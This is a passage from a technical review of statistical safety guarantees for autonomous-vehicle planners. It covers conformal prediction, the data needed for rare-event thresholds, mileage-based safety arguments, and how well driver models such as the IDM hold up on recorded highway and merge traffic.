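If the 99 recorded merges and the new one are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. If it ranks among the first 95, it is no larger than the radius, so the tube contains the whole new path with at least 95 percent probability. In general, the probability is at least 1 − δ. This guarantee holds for any predictor, but a bad predictor gets a large radius.

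The position k cannot exceed n, the number of errors in the list, so a finite radius needs at least 1/δ − 1 calibration cases. That is 19 cases for a δ of 5 percent and 999 for a δ of 0.1 percent. With exactly that many, the radius is the largest error in the set. With fewer, the only radius that satisfies the theorem is infinite, which leaves no space the planner can treat as safe.

### What the 95 percent averages over

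The 95 percent is an average over calibration sets as well as over new cases, and an engineer usually has only one calibration set. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) uses a formula for how much the coverage can vary between calibration sets. With 99 recordings and δ = 0.05, about one calibration set in ten gives a radius that covers fewer than 92 percent of new merges. With 9,999 recordings, that threshold rises to 94.7 percent, so more data largely removes the variation.

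The coverage guarantee is an average over situations, and more data doesn't change that. If nine drives in ten are on open road and one is at an intersection, a single radius could cover 99 percent of the open-road drives but only 59 percent of the intersection drives and still have 95 percent coverage overall.

In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calibrate separately for four kinds of scene. They use nuPlan, a public collection of more than 1,300 hours of driving, and a transformer that predicts several possible paths over the next eight seconds. The table gives the average area of the region around a predicted position and how often the regions contained the real path at every step.

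| Scene | Area, 90% target (m²) | Coverage | Area, 95% target (m²) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 96 | 96.9% | 529 | 99.0% |
| Pick-up and drop-off areas | 118 | 92.8% | 390 | 96.5% |
| Lane change | 233 | 88.3% | 657 | 93.7% |
| Intersection | 691 | 91.6% | 1,312 | 95.8% |

The regions differ enough to justify separate calibration. But a region of 1,312 square metres, the area of a square with sides of about 36 metres, would cover most of an ordinary intersection, and a planner that had to avoid it would wait. The test for coverage is also lenient, because a prediction counts as a success if the region around any one of the predicted paths contains the real path. Even by this test, the lane-change regions fell slightly short of both targets. A planner can't know in advance which region will contain the real path, so it has to avoid all of them.

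Each kind of scene needs its own calibration set, so four kinds at δ = 0.001 need at least 999 recordings each. The ego vehicle must also recognise which kind of scene it is in. Within each kind, the guarantee is still only an average over scenes of that kind, so a prediction region for intersections can still miss almost every driver who runs a red light.

Sorting by the driver's state would address this better. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) builds regions from recorded paths for each driving mode, and its modes can distinguish attentive from distracted drivers. A system inside the driver's own car can monitor the driver and choose the right mode, but the ego vehicle in a merge usually can't see whether the person behind is texting.

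### Traffic that changes after calibration

A radius calibrated on dry summer days may be too small in snow. Adaptive versions of conformal prediction therefore recalibrate during the drive. They widen the region after a miss and narrow it a little after each success, so that the share of misses approaches δ over a long period. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, object that extensions of this sort need continual recalibration or additional estimators, or give only time-averaged or worst-case guarantees. A time average can describe safety poorly because misses may cluster. If a vehicle misses five predictions in a hundred, all five could come in the same few minutes of heavy traffic, and the long-run figure would still be 5 percent. The region also widens only after a miss, which may be too late to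 avoid the driver whose movement was mispredicted.

Rahaman and colleagues' wider regions depend on a limit to the shift. To keep that limit small, they represent the changed environment with a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic samples, so the regions only have to allow for the difference between generated and real behaviour. They tested the method in a simulator. On the road, the limit would be hard to justify for conditions nobody has recorded.

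Börve and colleagues address a shortage of training data by planning for the worst case in a set of probability distributions close to the learned one. Their formula relates the amount of data to the guaranteed probability that this set contains the true distribution in a randomly drawn situation. In their simulated crossing, the human's choices depend on only two unknown numbers. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives no guarantee, although the planner did well in the simulation. The guaranteed probability is at best about 69 percent with a million examples and about 94 percent with a billion. None of these figures would apply if drivers behaved differently after training.

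### Calibrating the planner together with the predictor

A region around one predicted path does not by itself show that the chosen plan is safe. A planner compares many plans and picks one that has a good predicted outcome, so it tends to pick plans for which the predictions are too optimistic.

*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) therefore calibrates the whole process, from prediction to the choice of a plan. For each recorded drive, the program predicts how much clearance the chosen plan will leave to other road users, then compares this with the clearance the plan would have left given how they actually moved. The difference is the error that goes into the sorted list. If the calibrated correction is 1.4 metres, a plan with a predicted clearance of 2 metres gets a certificate for 0.6 metres, while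 a plan with a predicted clearance of 1 metre gets no certificate.

Successive moments in a drive resemble each other, so they aren't independent. Chang and Ahmed take only the largest error from each driving session and assume exchangeability between sessions. This makes the assumption more believable, but an hour of driving then counts as one calibration case instead of hundreds.

The experiment used 300 nuPlan sessions from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, half for calibration and half for testing. The planner chose among 15 paths over four seconds, and the target was for the promised clearance to hold in 90 percent of sessions (δ = 0.1). A method that relied on a single predicted future needed a correction of 1.43 metres and certified 69 percent of plans. Averaging the worst tenth of the predicted clearances instead reduced the correction to 0.03 metres and raised the share of certified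 plans to 87 percent. The promised clearance held in 93 percent of test sessions with the first method and 97 percent with the second.

The guarantee limits the share of all sessions in which a plan is certified but unsafe, so the share of certified plans that are unsafe can be higher than that limit. If the planner certifies 69 percent of plans and 10 percent of all plans are certified but unsafe, about one certified plan in seven is unsafe and the guarantee still holds. Both methods did much better in tests. The first gave false certificates in one session out of 150 and the second in three, too few to show which method makes more such errors.

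A small calibration set also makes the correction unstable. When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately with 50 sessions, the correction for the single-future method ranged from 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh to 2.70 metres in Singapore. With 50 sessions and δ = 0.1, the correction is the fifth-largest error, so a few bad predictions can determine it. Even with all 150 calibration sessions, the correction is infinite for any δ below about 0.007.

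These results come from recorded traffic, which could not react to the chosen plan. Chang and Ahmed also tried a version without the calibrated correction in closed-loop simulation and claim no guarantee there.

### A plan that changes how people drive

The ego vehicle's plan depends on the predictor's calibrated radius, the radius depends on how other drivers behave, and their behaviour depends on the plan. Suppose engineers calibrate a predictor on recordings of an ego vehicle that merges timidly and get a radius of 3 metres. The drivers in these recordings were easy to predict, so the next calibration gives 2 metres. With the smaller radius, the planner merges earlier and into tighter gaps. Some drivers now brake and others close the gap, but the 2-metre radius was calibrated on drivers who were responding to timid merging.

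Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break this circle by changing the plan in steps. They start with a radius large enough to be safe, such as 2 metres for a pedestrian, and run the resulting plan many times. From the new recordings they calculate a conformal radius, which is valid for the plan that produced them. Before changing the plan, they add a margin for people's reactions:

next radius = measured radius + β × size of the change in the plan

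Here β limits how far another road user's path can shift per unit of change in the ego vehicle's controls, and is unrelated to the rationality parameter. If β is 0.5 metres per m/s² and the new plan differs from the old one by 1 m/s², a measured radius of 1.2 metres becomes 1.7 metres. The guarantee then holds at each step, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give conditions under which the plan and the radius converge. They demonstrate the method on a simulated car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter.

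The method needs a value for β, and a recording of a single plan isn't enough to determine it. The method also assumes that people's reactions change gradually with the plan, which suits a pedestrian who drifts slightly to one side better than a driver who either yields or goes. Suppose that the driver in the merge yields instead of going if the autonomous vehicle brakes 0.1 m/s² less, and that yielding means slowing at 2 m/s². After four seconds, the driver is 16 metres behind where they would otherwise have been. β is then at least 160 metres for each m/s², so even a small change in the plan requires a very large margin.

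Each step also needs fresh recordings. To be 95 percent sure that the calibration set isn't misleading, the formula requires about 600 runs of each new plan when δ is 5 percent, 15,000 when it is 1 percent and 1.5 million when it is 0.1 percent. The number grows with the square of 1/δ, much faster than in ordinary split conformal prediction.

Binny and Dixit repeat the cycle of calibrating, driving and recalibrating until the radius stops changing. They prove that the radius converges if a change in it leads to a smaller change in the next one. For example, if a 1-metre increase changes the next radius by half a metre, the one after that changes by a quarter of a metre. If it changes the next radius by 2 metres, the proof no longer applies and the radius may never settle. The proof also excludes abrupt switches in behaviour. In simulations with two or three interacting vehicles or robots,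 the success rate improved by up to 9.6 percent compared with other conformal methods. However, the guarantee applies only to the final controller, and the earlier ones have to drive among people to collect the data.

### A best-case test on German highways

All of these experiments use thresholds between 1 and 20 percent. In 2021, Cheng and colleagues found no planner with a probabilistic guarantee for traffic or crowds that used a δ below 0.001. They estimate from American accident statistics that human drivers fail with a probability below 10⁻⁷ in every ten seconds of driving, and argue that autonomous vehicles should aim for about 10⁻⁸, or one failure in roughly 278,000 hours.

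To test whether driver models could support such a threshold, they used highD, a dataset of drone recordings of vehicles on German highways. They cut the recordings into ten-second pieces. The first two seconds, together with the positions and speeds of surrounding cars, described the situation, and the models had to predict the remaining eight.

They made the test as easy as possible in several ways:

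- Every test case had close matches in the training data, with similar surroundings and paths within two feet of each other for the first two seconds. The models never had to generalise to an unfamiliar situation.
- The models knew which lane each driver would end up in.
- An error counted only if it happened within two seconds, on the assumption that the ego vehicle would then make a new plan.

They first fitted a Gaussian to the training paths and counted how often test paths left the predicted region. The counts roughly matched the predictions for δ of 0.01 or more, but below that the model was badly wrong. Across the models they tested, the predicted probabilities of rare events were often off by several orders of magnitude. Combining two, three or four Gaussians did not help at low δ.

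The Gaussian regions were also too large to be useful. At a δ of about 10⁻⁷, the region for a car that normally stays in its lane spread into the neighbouring lanes, so other cars could hardly drive beside it. Even with regions this large, the model could still give the wrong probability of a swerve.

Noisily rational models fail the same test when the best-fitting value of a path depends on its squared distance from the ideal path. The exponential formula then produces a bell curve, so the model is the same Gaussian with the same errors, and Cheng and colleagues did not need to test it separately. Different payoffs would produce a different shape, and the test doesn't cover every possibility. But someone still has to choose that shape, and ordinary driving provides little evidence about its extremes, so the problem affects explicit driver models as much as neural networks.

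Cheng and colleagues confirmed with artificial data that the shape of the distribution matters. They fitted a Gaussian to 10,000 points and tested it on 10 million. The model was accurate even at low δ when the points came from a Gaussian. When they added uneven noise, points fell outside the predicted region about ten times as often as expected, and more training data did not help.

### Regions without an assumed shape

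Quantile regression does not assume a shape for the distribution. In this test, it fitted the narrowest tube that contained a share 1 − δ of the training paths. It was much more accurate than the Gaussian for δ above 0.1, but became unreliable as δ fell, because hardly any recorded paths lay outside the tube to locate its edge.

Driggs-Campbell and colleagues show how much the edge of a predicted region depends on a few cases. Their algorithm finds the smallest region that contains a chosen share of recorded paths and discards the rest as outliers. On artificial data with extreme values, discarding the first few outliers shrinks the region sharply, and discarding more makes little difference. A planner with a δ of 10 percent can ignore these outliers, but one with a δ of 10⁻⁸ has to include almost all of them, even though they are the cases with the least data.

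The smallest δ at which the quantile tubes were accurate was inversely proportional to the amount of data, so ten times as many recordings made it ten times smaller. The trend was almost perfectly regular, and it held for different highways and for artificial data. Cheng and colleagues extended it to a δ of 10⁻⁸ and estimated that this would require trillions of kilometres of driving. The exact figure is uncertain because the projection goes far beyond the values of δ they could test. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018.

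They also argue that a cleverer method couldn't escape this trend. Any method that draws a region sorts paths into those inside and those outside, so a result from learning theory applies. To guarantee an error of at most δ, the number of recordings must be at least proportional to

(1/δ) ln(1/δ) + d/δ

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the model is. It is the largest number of paths that the model could sort into "inside" and "outside" in every possible combination. If d is 1,000 and δ is 10⁻⁸, the first term is about 1.8 billion and the second is 100 billion.

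The reason is that only rare cases show where the boundary belongs. A million recordings would contain, on average, 0.01 one-in-100-million events. A more flexible region needs more of these events to fix its shape, which is why the formula includes d. The bound applies to methods that assume nothing about how the paths are distributed. A Gaussian needs far fewer recordings because it assumes the shape of the distribution, and the highway test shows what happens when that assumption is wrong.

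Conformal prediction needs less data because it estimates only one number and guarantees only average coverage. At δ = 10⁻⁸ it still needs 99,999,999 calibration cases, all exchangeable with the next case.

The other methods Cheng and colleagues considered did no better. Scenario optimisation, which draws a region around all observed paths, reached a δ of about 10⁻⁴ with 40,000 paths. Generative models produce one possible future at a time, so checking a threshold of 10⁻⁸ takes at least 100 million samples. At 0.05 seconds each, that is almost two months of computing for one prediction. Computers have become faster since 2021, but the check still needs as many samples. MotionLM generates 4,096 rollouts for a scene, which can't directly show any nonzero probability below 1 in 4,096.

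### Proving safety by mileage

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, which introduced RSS, had made a similar argument four years earlier against using the distance vehicles have driven to support claims of safety, as companies often do. It puts the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers in the United States at about one in a million hours. A vehicle with exactly this rate has about a 37 percent chance of driving a million hours without a fatal accident, so a clean record of that length can't distinguish it from a vehicle that never has fatal accidents.

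At 30 miles per hour, a million hours is 30 million miles. The paper argues that the public will expect autonomous vehicles to be a thousand times safer than people, which raises the distance to 30 billion miles. Both figures are low by the usual standards of statistics, because ruling out an accident rate with 95 percent confidence takes about three times the distance without a single accident.

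Any change to the planning software restarts the count of miles, because the change might introduce a new failure. The miles may also be easy ones on empty roads. Some companies instead count disengagements, the times when a safety driver had to take over. These happen more often than accidents, so a company can measure them sooner, but according to the paper they are unlikely to predict accidents in rare and difficult cases.

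Simulation can supply billions of miles, but the simulated drivers have to be accurate. Suppose a simulator correctly predicts the accident rate of one version of the software. A new version then makes an odd manoeuvre once in 100 million cases, which confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulator doesn't include this reaction, it will miss the crash, even though its prediction for the old version was right. As before, the problem is that the car's plan changes how people drive.

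The mileage argument is about accidents involving the whole vehicle, while Cheng and colleagues study how often other drivers leave a predicted region, which usually harms nobody. Either way, showing that an event happens less than once in N cases takes at least N cases.

### Independent layers

An engineer can reply that no single part of a vehicle has to be this reliable. If two sensing systems each miss an object about once in 30,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they will both miss the same object about once in a billion hours. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* relies on this calculation for sensing, and claims that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the system.

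Cheng and colleagues consider it fair to assume that sensors fail independently, but reject that assumption for predictions of human behaviour. A radar can work in fog that blinds a camera, but two networks trained on the same recordings are likely to mispredict the same driver. The five copies in Sun and colleagues' roundabout test often made the same wrong prediction. If two predictors each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁸. If the second fails in just 1 percent of the cases in which the first does, the joint rate is 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher.

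A safety layer that does not predict is a better candidate. When a network fails to foresee that the leader will brake, an RSS rule for following distance still protects the ego vehicle, provided the leader brakes no harder than the rule assumes. This covers many of the network's errors. The remaining danger comes from drivers who brake harder than that. Such braking is also rare in the training data, so the network is likely to miss it too, and multiplying the two failure rates would underestimate the risk that both fail together.

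### Larger fleets

Recordings have also become much more plentiful. Baniodeh and colleagues trained Waymo's networks on 447,000 hours of recordings, which contain about 160 million ten-second pieces. Conformal prediction needs about 100 million for a finite radius at 10⁻⁸. However, pieces from the same drive are not independent, and the recordings cover only particular places and one company's vehicles. The radius would also be the largest error in the collection, so if one recorded driver swerved across three lanes, the planner would have to allow for the same swerve from every car.

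Larger fleets help more with the mileage argument. If 10,000 vehicles each drove ten hours a day, they would cover a million hours in ten days, so a company could compare its vehicles' fatal accidents with the human rate soon after a software change. A billion hours would take the same fleet 27 years. Mileage can become good evidence that a vehicle is about as safe as a human driver, but no software version stays in use long enough for mileage to show that the vehicle is a thousand times safer. The evidence also comes only after people have shared the road with the vehicle.

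### Contracts that drivers are assumed to keep

People follow rules when they interact, such as signalling what they intend to do. Cheng and colleagues propose that engineers write these rules down as assume-guarantee contracts, rather than treat human behaviour purely as a random process. Each contract commits a road user to certain behaviour as long as others keep their side. In their example, a driver must not mislead others about their intentions, assuming that others do not mislead the driver. Under this contract, a driver who has begun to yield to a merging vehicle must not speed up and hit it.

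Learned components would still predict what a driver is likely to do, but the contract would exclude rare dangerous actions, so the planner would no longer need to estimate how often a yielding driver becomes an attacker. In the merge, this could remove much of the region that makes worst-case planners wait on the ramp.

The contract is also a structural assumption, like those in explicit driver models. It rules out some behaviour in advance, and the proof fails if that behaviour occurs. For example, a driver on the phone might slow down for an unrelated reason, appear to yield, and speed up again without ever having seen the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle would have merged because it treated the slowdown as a promise to yield, though the driver did not know of any promise and did not intend to mislead.

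Contracts make the missing evidence easier to collect. Because the rule is fixed in advance, engineers don't have to learn the shape of a region and can just count how often drivers break the rule. To show with 95 percent confidence that violations occur less than once in 100 million interactions, they would need about 300 million representative interactions with no violations. This is far less data than the trillions of kilometres needed for quantile tubes, but a single violation by a distracted driver would leave a sample of that size too small to support the claim.

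## Tests on recorded traffic

Every guarantee depends on some claim about how people drive, such as how hard they brake or how often they break a contract. These claims are easiest to check on recorded traffic. Drones and roadside cameras have filmed thousands of drivers who did not know they were being recorded and so had no reason to drive more carefully than usual. But none of them was responding to the ego vehicle, which limits what these tests can show.

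### Fitting a model to a driver

To fit the IDM to one recorded driver, a program starts a simulated follower where the real one started and moves the car ahead as recorded. It simulates the follower with one set of parameters, compares the resulting gap and speed with the recorded ones, and tries other parameters until the difference stops shrinking. Engineers call this process calibration, but it is unrelated to the calibration sets used in conformal prediction.

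The recording must contain enough variety to determine the model's parameters. If a driver follows steadily at 20 m/s with a gap of 34 metres, a time gap of 1.5 seconds and a standstill gap of 2 metres fit the data as well as 1.4 seconds and 4 metres. Only a recording that includes a change of speed can distinguish the two pairs. The comfortable braking rate cannot be estimated from steady following at all, because it drops out of the equation when both cars hold the same speed.

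A small error on the recording used to fit a model is weak evidence that the model predicts well, because the fitting program chose the parameters to make that error small. A fairer test uses drivers who were not in the fitting data, since the ego vehicle will also encounter such drivers on the road.

Moradipari, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Parameters for Modeling Traffic Participants*, ran such a test on NGSIM, a public collection of recordings from American highways. They fitted the IDM to 1,992 cars on a stretch of highway in Los Angeles between 7:50 and 8:05 a.m., and tested it on 1,484 cars from the next fifteen minutes. For each test car, their method measures speed, position within the lane and time gap over one second. It then finds the eight most similar training drivers and averages their parameters, which takes about a millisecond.

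The table compares this method with four others over ten seconds. One of the four estimated from the recordings what drivers seem to value, then trained a network by trial and error to drive accordingly.

| Method | Average error (m) | Error at the end (m) | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 7.94 | 14.36 | 1,467 |
| Network trained on a learned reward | 6.41 | 17.50 | 766 |
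| IDM with average parameters | 5.87 | 8.94 | 0 |
| IDM with parameters inferred from one second | 4.80 | 7.40 | 0 |
| IDM fitted to the test car's full ten seconds | 4.38 | 7.39 | 0 |

The last row shows roughly the lowest error the IDM can reach with the best parameters for each driver. It is not a prediction, because the program had already seen the path it was reproducing. Only about 0.4 of the 4.80 metres of error come from not knowing the driver. The rest comes mostly from the structure of the model, which here includes the assumptions that the car never changes lanes and that its desired speed is the speed limit. Longer observation does not reduce that part of the error. Doubling the observation time to two seconds left the error unchanged, and cutting it to 0.2 seconds raised the error only to 5.32 metres. The limit of 4.38 metres may be slightly too high, since some fitted parameters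 were at the edge of the range that Moradipari and colleagues allowed.

All the other cars in this test replayed their recorded motion and could not react, so Moradipari and colleagues counted only collisions that were the modelled car's fault.

Replay also can't always distinguish between models that explain the same behavior differently. On a busy ramp, drivers in the nearest lane might almost always slow down, and almost always have somebody merging in front of them. A model in which drivers slow down for the merging car fits these recordings well, but so does a model in which they slow down at that spot out of habit. The two models predict different behavior if the ego vehicle waits, or if it merges earlier than a person would. The planner has to predict what happens in those cases, and testing on more drivers from the same ramp would not show which model is right.

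### Eight hundred versions of the IDM

If most of the error comes from the structure of the model, a better structure should reduce it. In *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models?* (2026), Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues fitted 800 versions of the IDM to each of 109 recorded drivers from the United States, Germany and Japan. They started with five equations: the original, three published revisions, and a new one called the M-IDM. They then added layers that represent human limits and habits, such as slow perception, misjudged distances, looking several cars ahead, and adjusting the following gap to the traffic.

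The M-IDM differs from the original IDM only when the gap is shorter than the driver wants. It then omits the term for the desired speed, and above a critical speed the driver brakes at the comfortable rate or harder. For example, if a driver at 20 m/s has a desired gap 5 percent longer than the actual one, the original IDM with textbook highway values predicts braking at about 0.2 m/s². With the same values, the M-IDM predicts 1.5 m/s² if 20 m/s is above the critical speed.

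The five equations have similar errors when averaged over all drivers, because each equation suits different people. Punzo and colleagues therefore compared them driver by driver. The M-IDM was the most accurate of the five for 57 of the 109 drivers and the least accurate for three. The original IDM was the most accurate for ten and the least accurate for 44, but it had the advantage that its error depended least on the motion of the car ahead.

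The table shows what the best version of each human layer added to the M-IDM.

| Layer | Extra parameters | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up to three cars ahead | 2 | 20% |
| A desired time gap that varies at random | 6 | 27% |
| A variable delay in perception, which the driver partly compensates for | 10 | 32% |
| Errors of perception that grow when traffic is demanding | 10 | 34% |
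| All four | 22 | 81% |

These percentages measure how far a version is from the most accurate version for the same driver, among the drivers for whom it does relatively badly. They are not distances in metres. A reduction of 81 percent means the full version comes much closer to the best available fit, which may itself be poor.

The full version may also overfit, because it has 29 parameters and the German recordings average about 40 seconds. A model with that many parameters can fit a driver's accidental movements as well as their habits. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a test on held-out data would have been more informative, but most recordings were too short to divide. They also report that three quite different theories of how drivers adapt their gap got identical scores with one of the older equations, which they consider a possible symptom of overfitting.

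One check was independent of the fitting. It compared the number of cars per hour in simulations of whole lanes of traffic with measurements from the real roads. The plain M-IDM matched the Japanese road but gave too many cars per hour on the American and German ones. The preferred version, with 17 extra parameters, came close on all three. This is some evidence that the human layers describe real habits.

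### Fitted drivers who crash too often

Simulations for testing autonomous vehicles need modelled drivers who crash about as often as people do. The original IDM cannot provide this because it is collision-free by design, but adding perception delays and errors makes crashes possible. Punzo and colleagues tested whether versions of the model could crash by having the car ahead brake at 9 m/s² until it stopped. They consider versions that never crashed, whatever their parameters, unsuitable for safety studies.

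In simulations of ordinary traffic with the fitted parameters, most versions averaged at least one rear-end collision every 1,000 kilometres, about 10,000 times the rate on a large Italian motorway network. The versions that fitted the recordings best, including the preferred one, also crashed unrealistically often.

The layer that looks several cars ahead raised the collision rate roughly tenfold, even though looking further ahead should help a driver avoid collisions. This is probably because the layer averages the gaps between successive cars. For example, if the car in front is 15 metres away, the next two gaps are 20 and 60 metres, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the modelled driver behaves as if the car in front were 25.5 metres away. The layer improves the fit in ordinary traffic but becomes dangerous when a car further ahead pulls away.

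Recordings contain almost no crashes, so fitting a model to them does little to penalise parameters that cause crashes. Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap between ordinary and rare behaviour in their highD test. The problem is worse here because the parameters that most affect accuracy also most affect collisions. Punzo and colleagues conclude that engineers will have to trade accuracy against collision avoidance, at least with models of this type.

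### The IDM and a neural network on the same drivers

Neural networks do not have the IDM's fixed structure, so they could in principle avoid its errors. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering* (Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues, 2021) compared the IDM with a recurrent neural network on NGSIM and highD. The network learned by imitation. During training, a second network learned to distinguish its driving from recorded driving, and the first learned to make this difficult.

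They compared it with three versions of the IDM: one with standard parameters, one with parameters from an earlier fit to a group of drivers, and one in which a particle filter estimated each driver's desired speed and randomness. Each method controlled 20 cars for five seconds in 15 scenes from each dataset. The table shows the final position error and the cumulative number of collisions.

| Method | Error, NGSIM (m) | Error, highD (m) | Collisions, NGSIM | Collisions, highD |
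|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, particle filter | 5.9 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| IDM, earlier fit | 7.3 | 35.1 | 0 | 0 |
| IDM, standard parameters | 27.8 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network | 10.4 | 13.6 | 53 | 15 |
| Constant speed | 6.2 | 2.4 | 113 | 0 |

The filtered IDM was more accurate than the network on both datasets and had no collisions. However, the paper describes no separate set of test drivers, and the filter seems to have learned from the same five seconds it then had to reproduce. The network also predates transformer models such as MotionLM, so the result is weak evidence about current predictors.

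On highD, a model that assumes every car keeps its speed beat all the other methods by a wide margin. Traffic there flows freely and changes little in five seconds, so a low error on such recordings may be due more to the steady traffic than to the quality of the model. On the congested American highway, the same assumption produced more than a hundred collisions.

The earlier fit did well on NGSIM but very badly on highD, where it was off by 35 metres. Its desired speed is 17.8 m/s (64 km/h), so it predicts that German motorway drivers will travel at the pace of a congested American road. This mistake shows the weakness of an explicit model, but also its convenience, because an engineer can find the mistake by checking one parameter.

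Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested merging on recordings of 87 vehicles. Their version of the IDM had a cooperation parameter running from 0, for a driver who ignores merging cars, to 1, for one who always makes room. Fully cooperative simulated drivers never collided but slowed almost to a halt. When the filter learned the cooperation level, the cars also avoided collisions, and their speeds were the closest to the real ones. Twenty-one people who watched videos of real and simulated merges could tell them apart only about 56 percent of the time.

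The filter took 30 seconds on a desktop processor to handle five seconds of traffic with 20 cars, which is too slow for a vehicle that has to predict while it drives.

### Which guarantee survives the learning

The filtered IDM is a gray-box model, as is the IDM whose parameters Moradipari and colleagues infer from one second. Jung, Senanayake and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Gray Box Model for Characterizing Driver Behavior*, extend the approach to lane changes by combining the IDM with a rule called MOBIL. Under this rule, a driver changes lanes if

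own gain + p × (neighbours' gain) > threshold

where the gains are changes in acceleration and p is the driver's politeness. If changing lanes would gain the driver 0.5 m/s² and cost the neighbours 0.6 m/s² in total, a driver with a politeness of 0.5 scores 0.2 and changes lanes, given the usual threshold of 0.1. A driver with a politeness of 1 scores −0.1 and stays. The rule also forbids any lane change that would make the new follower brake harder than a set limit.

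Jung and colleagues learn four parameters: desired speed, politeness, and two that control randomness. Their method, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess about how likely each parameter value is. It calculates how well each value explains every recorded movement, uses the results to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the guess stops changing. The table compares the method's errors, averaged over five seconds, with those of a particle filter on highway recordings from the public INTERACTION dataset.

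| Data points per car | Particle filter (m) | Expectation-maximisation (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.11 | 4.29 |
| 50 | 3.38 | 2.71 |
| About 200 (all) | 1.53 | 1.62 |

Standard parameters gave an error of 4.22 metres, so ten data points per car were too few to learn anything useful. Expectation-maximisation did better with 50 points, and the two methods were about equal with all the data. The results with all the data probably overstate the methods' accuracy, since Jung and colleagues also do not mention separate test drivers.

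The standard model had no collisions, while the learned models had collision frequencies of 0.0059 for the particle filter and 0.0032 for expectation-maximisation. These collisions occur because both methods draw each acceleration from a bell curve around the IDM's value, so a modelled driver sometimes speeds up when the equation calls for braking. The IDM's collision-free property does not cover such a driver. Bhattacharyya and colleagues added the same kind of noise and observed no collisions on the two highways, but they simulated only about 50 minutes of driving there, summed over all cars.

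The limit on lane changes still holds, because the program gives a lane change a probability of exactly zero whenever the rule forbids it. Neither learned model produced any hard braking in the simulations, but this doesn't prove that they never would, because a bell curve sets no lower limit on acceleration.

Moradipari and colleagues use learning only to set the parameters of an equation they otherwise leave unchanged. Their method therefore keeps the collision-free property, which still depends on unrealistic assumptions about reactions and brakes.

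Physics-informed networks give up more of the structure. Engineers train such a network to reduce

error on the recordings + λ × departure from the IDM

where λ sets how strongly the equation pulls on the network. This can help when recordings are scarce, because the equation fills in where data are missing. But the second term only makes departures costly during training. Nothing prevents the network from departing from the IDM on the road, so it does not inherit the collision-free property, however large λ is. An engineer who wants a firm limit has to impose it on the network's output.

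Even a guarantee that still holds has limited value for prediction, because it applies to the modelled driver and not to the real one. If the ego vehicle predicts other drivers with a collision-free model, it will never predict that one of them is about to hit the car ahead. The property is useful in a simulator, where unrealistic crashes would spoil the test, but a planner that relies on it will underestimate the risk of other drivers crashing.

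### A reward model on German highways

Siebinga and colleagues examined a gray-box model that they rebuilt from an earlier controller and that does not use the IDM. In this model, a driver picks the actions with the highest reward over the next fifth of a second. The reward covers speed, lane position, the edge of the road and distance from other cars, and a program learns the weight of each from a single recorded lane change.

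The test used 5,581 changes to the left lane from the highD dataset. It excluded changes to the right because drivers in Germany must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the reward has no term for that rule.

Siebinga and colleagues made the test as easy as they could by starting each modelled driver in the scene it had learned from and giving it the surrounding cars' exact future movements. The learning still failed for 2,302 of the lane changes, apparently because the best fit often rewarded drivers for departing from their preferred speed. The other 3,279 modelled drivers behaved as follows.

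| Behaviour | Share of modelled drivers |
|---|---|
| Changed lanes, like the real driver | 40.2% |
| Hit another car | 26.7% |
| Stayed in the lane | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

If we include the failed attempts, the model reproduced fewer than a quarter of the lane changes. The modelled drivers who did change lanes crossed the line later than the real ones, roughly 2 seconds before they would have hit the car ahead at their current speed, compared with about 5 seconds for the real drivers. The modelled drivers who stayed in their lane tailgated the car ahead.

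The collisions happen because the reward measures danger by distance alone. Drivers who overtake often move into the left lane close to a car already there, which is safe if both travel at similar speeds. The program can fit this behaviour only by giving very little weight to keeping away from other cars. The modelled driver then has little reason to avoid the slower vehicle ahead, so it stays in the lane and hits that vehicle.

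The reward is misspecified, and learning its weights made the problem worse. With weights chosen by hand, the same reward would probably have produced lane changes at the wrong moment. Siebinga and colleagues doubt that more recordings would help much, and suggest replacing the distance with a measure of the time left before a collision.

The very short planning horizon and the use of a single example to train each modelled driver may explain some of the failures, but they don't seem to explain all of them. The reward-trained network in Moradipari and colleagues' test learned from almost 2,000 cars, with a penalty for collisions during training, and estimated the risk of a collision from the cars' positions. It still caused 766 collisions.

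### A model of how people decide to go

A driver waiting to turn across traffic has to judge whether the gap before the next car is long enough, a decision researchers call gap acceptance. In *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic*, Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) tested a model built from psychological theories of this decision. The modelled driver sees the other car's position with some error and works out what the other driver probably wants to do. Evidence for each possible action builds up over time, and the modelled driver switches to another action only when it has become clearly better. The program runs the model many times and predicts the probability that the driver goes first from the share of runs in which that happens.

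Schumann and colleagues compared it with Trajectron++ and with logistic regression, a simple statistical formula. They used a set of drone recordings from German roundabouts and two driving-simulator datasets covering left turns and crossings. They tested the models on randomly chosen cases and, in a harder test, on the most surprising fifth of the decisions, in which drivers accepted very short gaps or refused very long ones. They kept these surprising decisions out of the training data.

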